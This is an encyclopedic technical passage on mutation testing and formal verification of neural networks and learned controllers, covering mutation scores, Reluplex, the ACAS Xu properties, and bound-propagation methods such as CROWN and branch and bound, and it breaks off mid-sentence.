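# Mutation Testing and Formal Verification of Neural Networks and Learned Controllers

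## Mutation testing and formal proof before neural networks

Mutation testing and formal verification are two software engineering methods for judging how far to trust a program. Mutation testing plants small faults in the program and reruns its tests to see whether any fail. Formal verification proves mathematically that the program meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated set, including untried ones. Both methods are decades older than current AI. From the 2010s onward, researchers adapted them to neural networks, whose behaviour is learned from data rather than programmed, and to controllers built from such networks.

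### Networks and learned controllers

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it. In the simplest kind, the feed-forward network, the input is a list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel in an image, say) that passes through a series of layers in one direction, without loops. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants called biases, and applies a simple activation function to each resulting number. One such number together with its activation makes up a neuron. The most common activation function in this field is ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with one hidden layer then computes

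f(x) = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂

and deeper networks repeat the inner step. Because ReLU bends only at zero, the whole function is piecewise linear: the space of inputs divides into regions, and inside each region the network is an ordinary linear formula. A network that classifies images produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer.

Training sets the network's weights. It starts with random values, runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of these adjustments, training stops and the weights stay fixed. The US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes such a "learned" model from a "learning" model, which keeps changing in service, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The distinction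 matters for both testing and proof because a result about one set of weights no longer applies when the weights change.

A learned controller is a network that reads the state of a physical system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and chooses the next action. Engineers train it to imitate an existing controller or let it learn by trial and error, guided by a reward. Each action changes the state the network reads next. If f is the network and g the physics, then at each time step t the action is uₜ = f(xₜ) and the next state is xₜ₊₁ = g(xₜ, uₜ). Engineers call this combined system the closed loop. An error that would be harmless in a single image label can build up over hundreds of steps in the loop.

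### Mutation testing

Mutation testing dates from the 1970s. It is based on the observation, set out in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978), that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too.

The lecture *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* illustrates mutation testing with a program that returns the smaller of two numbers. If a < b, it returns a; otherwise it returns b. Suppose its only test calls the program with a = 1 and b = 2 and expects 1. Changing < to > produces an altered copy, called a mutant, and the rule "replace one comparison sign with another" is a mutation operator. The mutant returns 2 on the same test, so the test fails and is said to kill the mutant.

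Another mutant of the same program skips the comparison and always returns a. It survives because it gives the right answer on the test, which reveals a gap that a second test with a = 2 and b = 1 would close. A mutant that changes < to ≤ will survive every possible test, because when a equals b both branches return the same number. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the count. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) defines the mutation score as the number of killed mutants divided by the number of non-equivalent ones. The first test alone scores one out of two, and adding the second raises the score to two out of two.

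The score is harder to interpret for larger programs. No algorithm can decide in general whether a mutant is equivalent to the original program. Many other mutants are redundant, meaning that any test that kills some other mutant also kills them. Papadakis, Kintis and colleagues (2017) warn in *Mutation Testing Advances* that redundant mutants inflate the score. A score of 90% may therefore mean different things for different programs.

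Mutation testing relies on two hypotheses to connect mutants to real faults, which are often more complex than a single wrong sign. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) stated both formally in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so either the program P computes the intended function or some program in a set Φ of programs close to P does. Under this hypothesis, P must be correct if it gives the right answer on every test and the tests expose every program in Φ that computes something different from P. Φ may be enormous, but the coupling effect is the claim that tests which kill a small subset of it, the simple mutants, will also expose the rest.

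Neither hypothesis is a theorem about software in general, but Budd and colleagues proved the coupling effect for some very restricted programs, among them decision tables, which map combinations of yes-or-no conditions to actions. A table with n conditions has up to 2ⁿ different inputs, yet it needs at most two mutants per table entry and one test per mutant. The proof assumes that no two rules prescribe the same actions. Without that assumption, Budd and colleagues found two tables that behave differently in general but prescribe the same actions on every test in a set that kills all the killable mutants of one of them.

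### How well mutants stand in for real faults

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied the question empirically for ordinary software in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* They isolated 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five open-source Java programs totaling 321,000 lines of code. For each fault, they compared the developers' tests with and without the test that exposed it. If the exposing test also killed mutants that the other tests had missed, they counted the fault as coupled to those mutants.

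This held for 73% of the faults. Another 10% would have needed stronger or additional mutation operators. No obvious operator would have covered the remaining 17%, mostly because the developers had used the wrong algorithm and had to rewrite it. When the exposing test ran no new lines of code, it killed only two additional mutants on average, so the mutation score can barely change even when the tests have improved enough to expose a fault.

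Since 2014, Google has shown mutants to its programmers during code review, as comments on the lines they have just changed. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) analysed almost 15 million of these mutants. Where programmers had seen more mutants in a file, they wrote more tests for it, and fewer new mutants survived. The study was not a randomised trial, but the researchers checked several other explanations, such as the size of the changes. They also generated mutants for 1,502 high-priority bugs, using the code as it stood before each fix. For 1,043 of the bugs (70%), at least one mutant survived the old tests but was killed by the tests that came with the fix. A programmer would have seen a live mutant in the lines that needed fixing, in code that the existing tests already executed. It is a reasonable guess, but still a guess,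 that the programmer would then have written the right test. The other 30% included many faults of the kind that Just and colleagues had found, and Petrović and colleagues reached the same conclusion, that mutants help to check whether an algorithm is implemented correctly but not whether it is the right algorithm.

The evidence for using mutation scores to rank test suites is weaker. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, found only weak correlations between the scores and the detection of real faults, although the suites with the highest scores did find significantly more faults than random suites of the same size. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, studied over 100,000 tests written by 11 large language models. The scores were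 informative for comparing one model's tests with another's, provided that the code given to the models was free of bugs. Mutation analysis did not apply where the code might already contain the bug, because it requires tests that pass on the original program. This requirement is hard to meet for neural networks, since a trained classifier nearly always gets some of its test inputs wrong.

### Formal verification

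However good the tests, they try finitely many inputs. Formal verification starts from a property, also called a specification, which is a precise statement of the form

for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y

where X is a set of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs. A verifier is a program that tries to prove the property or to find a counterexample, meaning an input in X whose output falls outside Y. It may also give up and report that it does not know. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. A tool that tries a thousand random inputs, sees no failure and reports "proved" is unsound. A tool that always answers "unknown" is perfectly sound, and useless.

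The program for the smaller of two numbers can serve again, because a small ReLU network computes the same function:

min(a, b) = b − max(0, b − a)

Suppose we want to prove that the output lies between 0 and 1 whenever a and b both do. If b is at most a, the ReLU gives 0 and the output is b. If b is greater than a, the ReLU gives b − a and the output is a. The output is always either a or b, so these two cases prove the property for all of the infinitely many allowed inputs. If one weight were wrong and the network computed b − 2·max(0, b − a), the input a = 0, b = 1 would be a counterexample, because the output would be −1.

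A proof shows only that a program satisfies the stated property. A function that always returns b satisfies the same property, and a verifier would correctly prove that it does, even though the function does not compute a minimum. The test a = 1, b = 2 exposes the mistake. For many tasks, the hard part is thinking of the property that matters.

No verifier can be both sound and complete for programs in general, because loops can run for any length of time, which makes the question undecidable. Feed-forward ReLU networks have no loops, and each of their n ReLUs is either on (passing its input through) or off (giving zero), so there are at most 2ⁿ cases, each of them linear. A sound and complete verifier is therefore possible in principle. In practice, there can be too many cases to check one by one. The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance, an early target of exact proofs, have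 300 ReLUs each, which gives up to about 10⁹⁰ cases.

### Where older assurance methods lose their grip

Most makers of safety-critical software write down requirements, trace the code back to them, and measure structural coverage (the share of the code that the tests execute), but they do not prove whole programs correct. Bezzecchi and colleagues, engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics company, describe how all three practices fail on a learned component.

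The first difficulty with neural networks is specifying the requirements. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make up a runway, so developers collect pictures of runways and leave the requirement implicit in the data. Traceability also fails, because an auditor cannot link one weight among millions to the requirement it serves, as they could with a line of ordinary code.

Structural coverage fails differently, because it becomes too easy to achieve. In the ordinary program for the smaller of two numbers, the test a = 1, b = 2 executes "return a" and never reaches "return b", and a coverage tool reports the gap. In the network version, every input runs through every multiplication and addition, so one test can yield 100% coverage of a network of any size. Counting the two sides of each max(0, z) in the code hardly helps, because a single input to a large network normally switches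 some neurons on and others off. Inputs differ in the combination of neurons they switch on, which ordinary coverage does not measure.

*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) points out that the two hypotheses behind mutation testing also do not carry over directly to neural networks. The competent programmer hypothesis, for example, concerns code that programmers write, but training sets a network's weights. A fault can enter through the training data, the training program or the finished network, and each needs its own mutation operators. Because training is partly random, two runs of the same faultless code produce different networks, so a difference in behaviour no longer proves that a mutant is faulty. Aviation regulators accept that the existing standards are not enough and have begun to draft new ones.

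### Adversarial examples and local robustness

The demand for proofs came largely from a December 2013 paper in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make an accurate image classifier give a wrong answer by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A year later, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy showed that a single quick calculation was enough to find such changes. The altered inputs became known as adversarial examples. They showed that high accuracy on a test set did not guarantee correct answers on inputs very close to those in the set.

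The property that rules out adversarial examples around a given input x is local robustness. It requires that no input within a distance ε of x changes the predicted class:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x′) = argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ is the score for class i, and argmax picks the class with the highest score. The distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel, so ε = 0.01 lets every pixel shift at once by up to one hundredth of the brightness scale. Even tiny changes produce too many possible images to test one by one. If each pixel in a 28-by-28 grey image can stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ variants, about 10³⁷⁴.

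Local robustness appeals to researchers because they can specify it without defining what a cat or a runway looks like. But it only compares the network's output on one input with its outputs on neighbouring inputs, not with the correct answer. If the network classifies a picture of a 1 as a 7, a proof of local robustness shows that it also classifies all the neighbouring pictures as 7s.

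## The first exact proofs about neural networks, 2010 to 2018

### A robot arm and three hidden neurons

Formal verification of trained neural networks began in 2010 with a very small network. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella studied a network with six inputs and three hidden neurons. It takes the six joint angles of an industrial robot arm and predicts the position of the arm's tip along one axis. They had trained it on 141 examples, and its typical error was 2.4 centimetres. The positions in those examples were all between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, and Pulina and Tacchella wanted to prove that no combination of angles would make the network predict a position outside that range.

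The neurons in Pulina and Tacchella's network used a smooth S-shaped activation function, which is much harder to reason about exactly than ReLU. They therefore covered the curve with a row of boxes and gave the boxes to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints. Any range the solver proves for the boxes also holds for the curve inside them. But a counterexample may be spurious, because the boxes allow outputs that the real network never gives. If it is, their tool narrows the boxes and tries again.

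The tool found inputs that pushed the prediction beyond ±0.55 metres and proved that the prediction always stays within ±0.575 metres, a range 64% wider than the desired one. When the tool also added the spurious counterexamples to the training data and retrained the network, it could prove a range of ±0.45 metres. These checks took seconds only because the boxes were coarse. For one property, making the boxes a hundredth as wide raised the solver's time from 0.13 seconds to about 27 hours.

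### An example to solve by hand

ReLU networks need no boxes, because they are already piecewise linear. Take a network with two inputs, both between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Suppose the property to prove is that y is always below 2.5. The two neurons give four activation patterns:

- both on: y = 2x₁
- only the x₁ + x₂ neuron on: y = x₁ + x₂
- only the x₁ − x₂ neuron on: y = x₁ − x₂
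- both off: y = 0

None of these formulas can exceed 2 for the allowed inputs, and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives 2. The exact maximum is therefore 2, and the property holds. The stricter property "y is below 1.5" is false because the same input is a counterexample.

Within one pattern, the task is a linear program, which means maximising a linear formula subject to linear inequalities. Computers solve linear programs efficiently even with thousands of variables. Larger networks are hard to verify because they have so many patterns.

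### One switch per neuron

Engineers have long used mixed-integer solvers, which handle linear constraints where some of the variables must be whole numbers. Several groups applied them to ReLU networks in 2017, among them Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between known limits l and u, with l below zero and u above it. A switch δ then expresses its output a = max(0, z) exactly:

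a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ), δ ∈ {0, 1}

If δ = 1, the fourth condition becomes a ≤ z, which together with a ≥ z forces a = z. If δ = 0, the third condition becomes a ≤ 0, which together with a ≥ 0 forces a = 0. In both cases, the other upper limit on a holds automatically because z stays between l and u.

In the example, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2. The conditions on a₁ are therefore a₁ ≥ 0, a₁ ≥ z₁, a₁ ≤ 2δ₁ and a₁ ≤ z₁ + 2(1 − δ₁), and those on a₂ have the same form. A solver that maximises a₁ + a₂ under these conditions returns 2. If the switches δ₁ and δ₂ could take fractional values, the maximum would be 3, which would not prove the property.

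A neuron whose input cannot change sign within the input set is always on or always off, so it needs no switch. Only the other neurons, called unstable neurons, add cases to check.

### Reluplex: split only when necessary

Earlier in 2017, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) had presented a verifier based on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex assigns the variables values that satisfy the equations linking them, though some values may lie outside their limits. It moves one such variable back within its limits, adjusts others to keep the equations true, and repeats. It stops when every variable is within its limits, or when one is outside and no adjustment can bring it back, which proves that there is no solution.

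Reluplex treats the input z and the output a of each ReLU as two separate variables and lets them disagree for a while. It looks for a counterexample as follows:

1. Bring any variable that is outside its limits back inside, as in ordinary simplex.
2. When all limits hold, find a neuron where a differs from max(0, z) and change one of the two to match. This may push another variable outside its limits, which means returning to step 1.
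3. If the same neuron has needed five repairs, split the problem into a case with z ≥ 0 and a case with z ≤ 0. The neuron is linear in each.
4. Stop with a counterexample when all limits and all ReLUs hold, or with a proof when every case has turned out to be impossible.

To test "y is below 1.5" on the example network, Reluplex looks for an input with y ≥ 1.5. All variables start at 0, so y is too small, and setting a₁ = 1.5 corrects it. Now a₁ doesn't match z₁, which is still 0. Raising z₁ to 1.5 requires x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, and because neither input may exceed 1, the simplex steps can set x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5. This makes z₂ = 0.5, so a₂ must also rise to 0.5, and y becomes 2. All the constraints now hold, so Reluplex has found a counterexample without any splits.

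No such repair can succeed for "y is below 2.5", so Reluplex has to split. If z₁ ≤ 0, then y equals a₂, which is at most 2, so the property holds. If z₁ ≥ 0, splitting on z₂ gives two more cases, and y is at most 2 in both. That makes three cases instead of four. The reduction is far larger in big networks. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the neurons, the tightened limits settled the rest.

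Reluplex and five general-purpose solvers were tested on eight simple queries about networks with 300 neurons. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. The best of the other solvers, the commercial solver Gurobi, answered three with four hours allowed per query.

The comparison understated how fast mixed-integer solving could be, because Katz and colleagues had given Gurobi one very large constant for every neuron in place of the limits l and u. Tjeng and colleagues tested how much these limits matter by verifying a classifier of handwritten digits. Their verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image with l and u, and 4,598 seconds when they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. With tight limits, their verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that fools a digit classifier.

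### Why the worst case stays hard

Katz and colleagues also argued that the search for a counterexample is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would yield one for every problem in the class. Nobody knows of such an algorithm.

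The proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether any choice of true and false satisfies a formula such as

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

Let each letter be an input of the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Two small pieces of network then do the logic:

not p = 1 − p
p or q or r = 1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − r)

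The second piece outputs 0 if all three inputs are 0. If one or more inputs are 1, the ReLU gives 0 and the piece outputs exactly 1. The output neuron adds up the values of the three bracketed clauses, so it reaches 3 exactly when the formula is true. Any verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach 3 could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

One gap remains, because network inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added a piece meant to exclude them, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that it lets every value between 0 and 1 through. Their replacement requires

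max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) = ½

The left side is the distance of x from ½, so only 0 and 1 pass. They also repaired the argument that the problem is in NP. A proposed input might need too many digits to check in polynomial time, so they used the neurons' on/off pattern as the proposed solution instead. Checking that pattern only requires solving a linear program.

The claim of NP-completeness therefore stands, and Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. If the number of ReLUs is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, regardless of the number of inputs. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier.

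### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

The main test for Reluplex was ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had computed the advice in advance as a table of scores for 120 million situations. The table took up over 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a neural network trained to reproduce the scores in a thousandth of the space. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency.

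Katz and colleagues worked with a prototype that divided the task among 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes five inputs, which are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

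Developers had previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten properties that cover whole ranges of situations. Under Property 3, for example, the network must not output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with both at high speed. Property 5 requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left.

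| Property, in brief | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 4.6 days |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 hours |
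| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | refuted | 11 hours |
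| 9. Intruder near after "weak right": strong left | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away, in another network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real error in the network, which disagreed with the original table, as simulations had already suggested. The developers planned to retrain it. Property 2 was too strict. The networks are biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the intruder is far away, and the developers accepted this behaviour. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) also reported that a rounding bug made Reluplex give false counterexamples to property 2 on two networks that satisfy it. Katz and colleagues had warned that their use of rounded arithmetic did not guarantee soundness.

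They also checked local robustness around five arbitrary inputs to one network, at five distances each. The checks took between one second and four hours. Around one input, the time rose from 6 seconds at ε = 0.01 to four hours at ε = 0.1.

The proofs do not show that the aircraft will fly safely. Property 3 rules out only the advice "clear of conflict", so a network that turned the aircraft into the intruder's path would still satisfy it. Showing that following the advice prevents collisions requires analyzing the closed loop, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

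### New expectations, and the obstacle of images

A 2003 survey, quoted in the blog post *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016), concluded that neural networks did not fit the existing ways of developing and certifying software. Before Reluplex, dedicated verifiers had handled at most about 20 hidden neurons. Reluplex proved useful properties of networks with 300, designed for the ACAS Xu aircraft system, and led later verifiers to compete on speed. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) presented a tool that computes bounds on the outputs and repeatedly halves the input ranges. It settled the ten properties up to 200 times faster on average, including the cases where Reluplex had timed out. ACAS Xu is still among the benchmarks in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International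 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, and the winning tool still uses a mixed-integer encoding for smaller networks.

Image classifiers were harder to verify. Halving the range of each of five inputs once produces 32 smaller regions, but doing the same for the 784 pixels of a small digit image produces about 10²³⁶. Splitting on neurons avoids this growth, but image networks also have many more neurons. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) presented another exact verifier and reported that the verifier was fragile and prone to timeouts on difficult properties of a digit classifier. Engineers also could not state properties of images in feet and degrees, as they had for ACAS Xu, so most work on images checked local robustness instead.

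Tjeng and colleagues verified some large image networks, and their measurements help explain when this is possible. They compared two digit classifiers with the same layout and 4,804 ReLUs each, both trained to resist small changes to the pixels. At ε = 0.1, the first had 121 unstable neurons per image on average and took 3.5 seconds to check, while the second had 546 and took 136 seconds. The first was trained with a method that minimises a provable bound on the worst-case error, which tends to leave fewer neurons unstable.

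Such training greatly reduced accuracy on colour photographs. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues checked had 107,496 ReLUs, and their verifier ran out of time on only 0.31% of the test images. But the network misclassified 73% of the test images even when they were unaltered.

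## Bounding outputs and splitting into cases, 2018 to 2022

The exact verifiers of 2017 slowed down sharply as the number of unstable neurons grew. Their successors start with a faster calculation, bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on each neuron's value, layer by layer. These limits may be wider than the true range. If they are too wide to prove the property, the verifier splits the problem into cases and computes new limits for each.

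### Intervals

The simplest limits are intervals, which give a lowest and highest value for each neuron. In the example network y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂), x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. The inputs to the two neurons, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, therefore lie between −2 and 2. The neurons' outputs, a₁ and a₂, lie between 0 and 2, so y lies between 0 and 4.

The true maximum is 2, so these limits are sound but too wide to prove that y is always below 2.5. They are too wide because the interval calculation treats the two neurons as independent, even though they share inputs. In fact, z₁ and z₂ cannot both be 2 at once, because the first requires x₂ to be 1 and the second requires it to be −1. In a deep network, these errors accumulate from layer to layer. But computing the intervals takes little more computation than running the network twice.

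### Two lines around each ReLU

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. If z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then the output a = max(0, z) satisfies

a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) and a ≥ αz, for any α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve, and the lower line passes through the bend. A stable neuron needs no approximation because it is already linear.

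In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper line is a ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, which intervals could not achieve, and the limit falls from 4 to 3. That is still not below 2.5.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, turned this calculation into a method for networks of any depth, which they called CROWN. It works backwards from the output by back-substitution:

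1. Write the output as a linear formula in the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each of those outputs by one of its two lines. For an upper limit, use the upper line where the coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative.
3. Replace each z by its formula in the previous layer's outputs, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

The result is a single linear formula, w·x + c. If each input can move by at most ε from a starting point x₀, the largest value of the formula is w·x₀ + c + ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), so no solver is needed. To draw the lines, CROWN needs l and u for every hidden neuron. It finds them by treating each hidden neuron as an output, starting with the first layer. For m layers of n neurons, the total time grows in proportion to m²n³, whereas exact verification can take exponential time.

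CROWN sets the lower slope α to 1 if u ≥ −l and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. The earlier method Fast-Lin always used parallel upper and lower lines. On a seven-layer classifier of small colour photographs, CROWN's choice of slope raised the average change per pixel that could be proved harmless from 0.00134 to 0.00169, or by 26%. The average time rose from 9 to 17 seconds. CROWN also handles smooth activation functions, which it encloses between tangents and chords, with about 20% more computation.

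CROWN needed about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons, while Reluplex had needed hours for some queries about a network with 300. However, Reluplex can find the smallest input change that fools a network, whereas CROWN only proves a lower bound on the size of that change.

Gagandeep Singh and colleagues published a closely related method, DeepPoly, in 2019. Xu, Zhang and colleagues classify both methods as backward linear relaxation in *Fast and Complete* (2020).

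### Zonotopes and star sets

Other verifiers carry a geometric shape, such as a zonotope, forwards through the network. A zonotope describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, each ranging from −1 to 1. In the example, x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, so z₁ = e₁ + e₂ and z₂ = e₁ − e₂. Linear layers lose no precision because the shared terms record how the neurons depend on each other.

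An unstable ReLU does lose some. The zonotope encloses it between two parallel lines, here z/2 and z/2 + 1, and a new noise term covers the gap:

a₁ = z₁/2 + ½ + ½e₃
a₂ = z₂/2 + ½ + ½e₄

The sum is y = e₁ + 1 + ½e₃ + ½e₄, which ranges from −1 to 3. Two current verifiers, CORA and PyRAT, rely on zonotopes. CORA processes them in batches on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of similar calculations at once.

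A star set also consists of a centre and multiples of some variables, but arbitrary linear inequalities can restrict those variables. It can therefore represent the whole triangle around an unstable ReLU, given by a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), whereas CROWN has to pick one lower line. Computing a bound from a star set requires solving a linear program.

Star sets can also be exact. The verifier cuts a star in two where z = 0 and keeps both halves, so the number of stars can double at each unstable neuron. Ladner and colleagues describe a verifier called NNV that first tries approximate stars and switches to exact ones if those fail. When a property is false, the exact stars let NNV construct the complete set of counterexamples.

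Applied to the example network, the methods prove these ranges:

| Method | Proved range of y |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 |
| Zonotope | −1 to 3 |
| CROWN, with its usual slopes | −2 to 3 |
| Approximate star set | 0 to 3 |
| Exact star set | 0 to 2 (the true range) |

A more elaborate method does not always give a better bound. CROWN's rule sets both lower slopes to 1, which yields y ≥ 2x₁ ≥ −2, a worse lower bound than plain intervals give.

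### Branch and bound

None of the approximate methods in the table proves that y is below 2.5. Splitting into the same three cases that Reluplex needed does prove it, but now the bounds determine where to split. If z₁ ≤ 0, the upper line gives y ≤ z₂/2 + 1 ≤ 2, which is enough. If z₁ ≥ 0, it gives only y ≤ z₁ + z₂/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can still reach 3, so this case needs a second split, on z₂. Both neurons are then fixed, and y is at most 2 in either part.

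Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, pointed out that this is an instance of branch and bound, a long-established scheme for optimisation. They first restate the property as a question about a minimum. For "y is below 2.5", an extra final layer computes 2.5 − y, and the property holds if the minimum of this new output is positive. The verifier keeps a list of unsettled cases and repeats four steps:

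1. Pick a case from the list.
2. Split it, either on a neuron's sign or on the range of an input.
3. For each part, compute a lower limit on the minimum. If the limit is positive, discard the part, because it cannot contain a counterexample. Otherwise add it to the list.
4. Try some concrete inputs. If one gives a negative output, it is a counterexample and the search ends.

An empty list means the property is proved. Designers can choose the search order, the splitting rule and the bounding method separately. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet, another exact verifier from 2017, both fit this scheme. Reluplex used a weak relaxation with the flat upper limit a ≤ u, which in the example allows y to reach 4. Planet used the sloping line, but had no rule for choosing which neuron to split first. By recombining these parts, Bunel and colleagues made verification almost 100 times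 faster than the previous best method.

The splitting rule matters most for images, where splitting on inputs soon becomes impractical. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced BaBSR, a rule for splitting on neurons that worked on image networks where earlier methods often failed. BaBSR quickly estimates how much each split would improve the limit and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. A later refinement, filtered smart branching, computes the new limits for the few best candidates before choosing one.

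### Choosing the slopes by gradient

Bunel and colleagues used linear programs, which give fairly tight bounds but are slow and run poorly on GPUs. CROWN-style bounds suit GPUs well because computing them resembles running the network forwards and backwards, but they were generally considered too loose for complete verification. Xu and colleagues tightened them by adjusting the lower slopes, a method now known as α-CROWN.

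The lower limit on y in the example shows what there is to gain. For slopes α₁ and α₂,

y ≥ α₁(x₁ + x₂) + α₂(x₁ − x₂)

and the smallest value of the right side is −2 times the larger slope. CROWN's rule sets both slopes to 1 and obtains −2. Lowering them to 0 raises the limit to 0, which is exact. α-CROWN finds such improvements by following the gradient, as training does, except that it adjusts the slopes and leaves the network's weights alone. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so the verifier can stop adjusting at any point and remain sound.

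α-CROWN can find a tighter limit than a linear program, even though a linear program finds the tightest limit that a given set of triangles allows. The triangles depend on l and u, which a linear program has to treat as fixed numbers because making them variables would make the problem nonlinear. In α-CROWN, l and u depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so improving those slopes also shrinks the triangles.

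Xu and colleagues computed bounds for 200 to 400 cases at a time on one GPU. On three classifiers of small colour photographs, their verifier was about 4, 10 and 20 times faster than the best one based on linear programs. On the harder properties of one network, however, it took 634 seconds on average, while another new GPU method took 628. Much of the advantage over linear programs therefore came from using a GPU.

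### Keeping track of the splits

Fast bounds created a new problem, which the example can also illustrate. Suppose the property is "y is above −1", and the verifier has reached the case where both neurons are on. Then y = 2x₁ exactly, and over all allowed inputs its minimum is −2. But both neurons are on only if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, and together these conditions imply x₁ ≥ 0. CROWN and α-CROWN replace the neurons by their linear formulas and then drop the conditions. No neurons remain to split, so the verifier is stuck on a true property. (Slopes of 0 would prove this particular property without any splits, but harder properties can leave a verifier stuck in the same way.)

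Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with such bounds is incomplete for this reason. Their solution was to send the stuck cases to a linear-program solver, which does respect the conditions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to keep the conditions within bound propagation. They used Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for moving constraints into the formula that is being optimised. In the stuck case this gives

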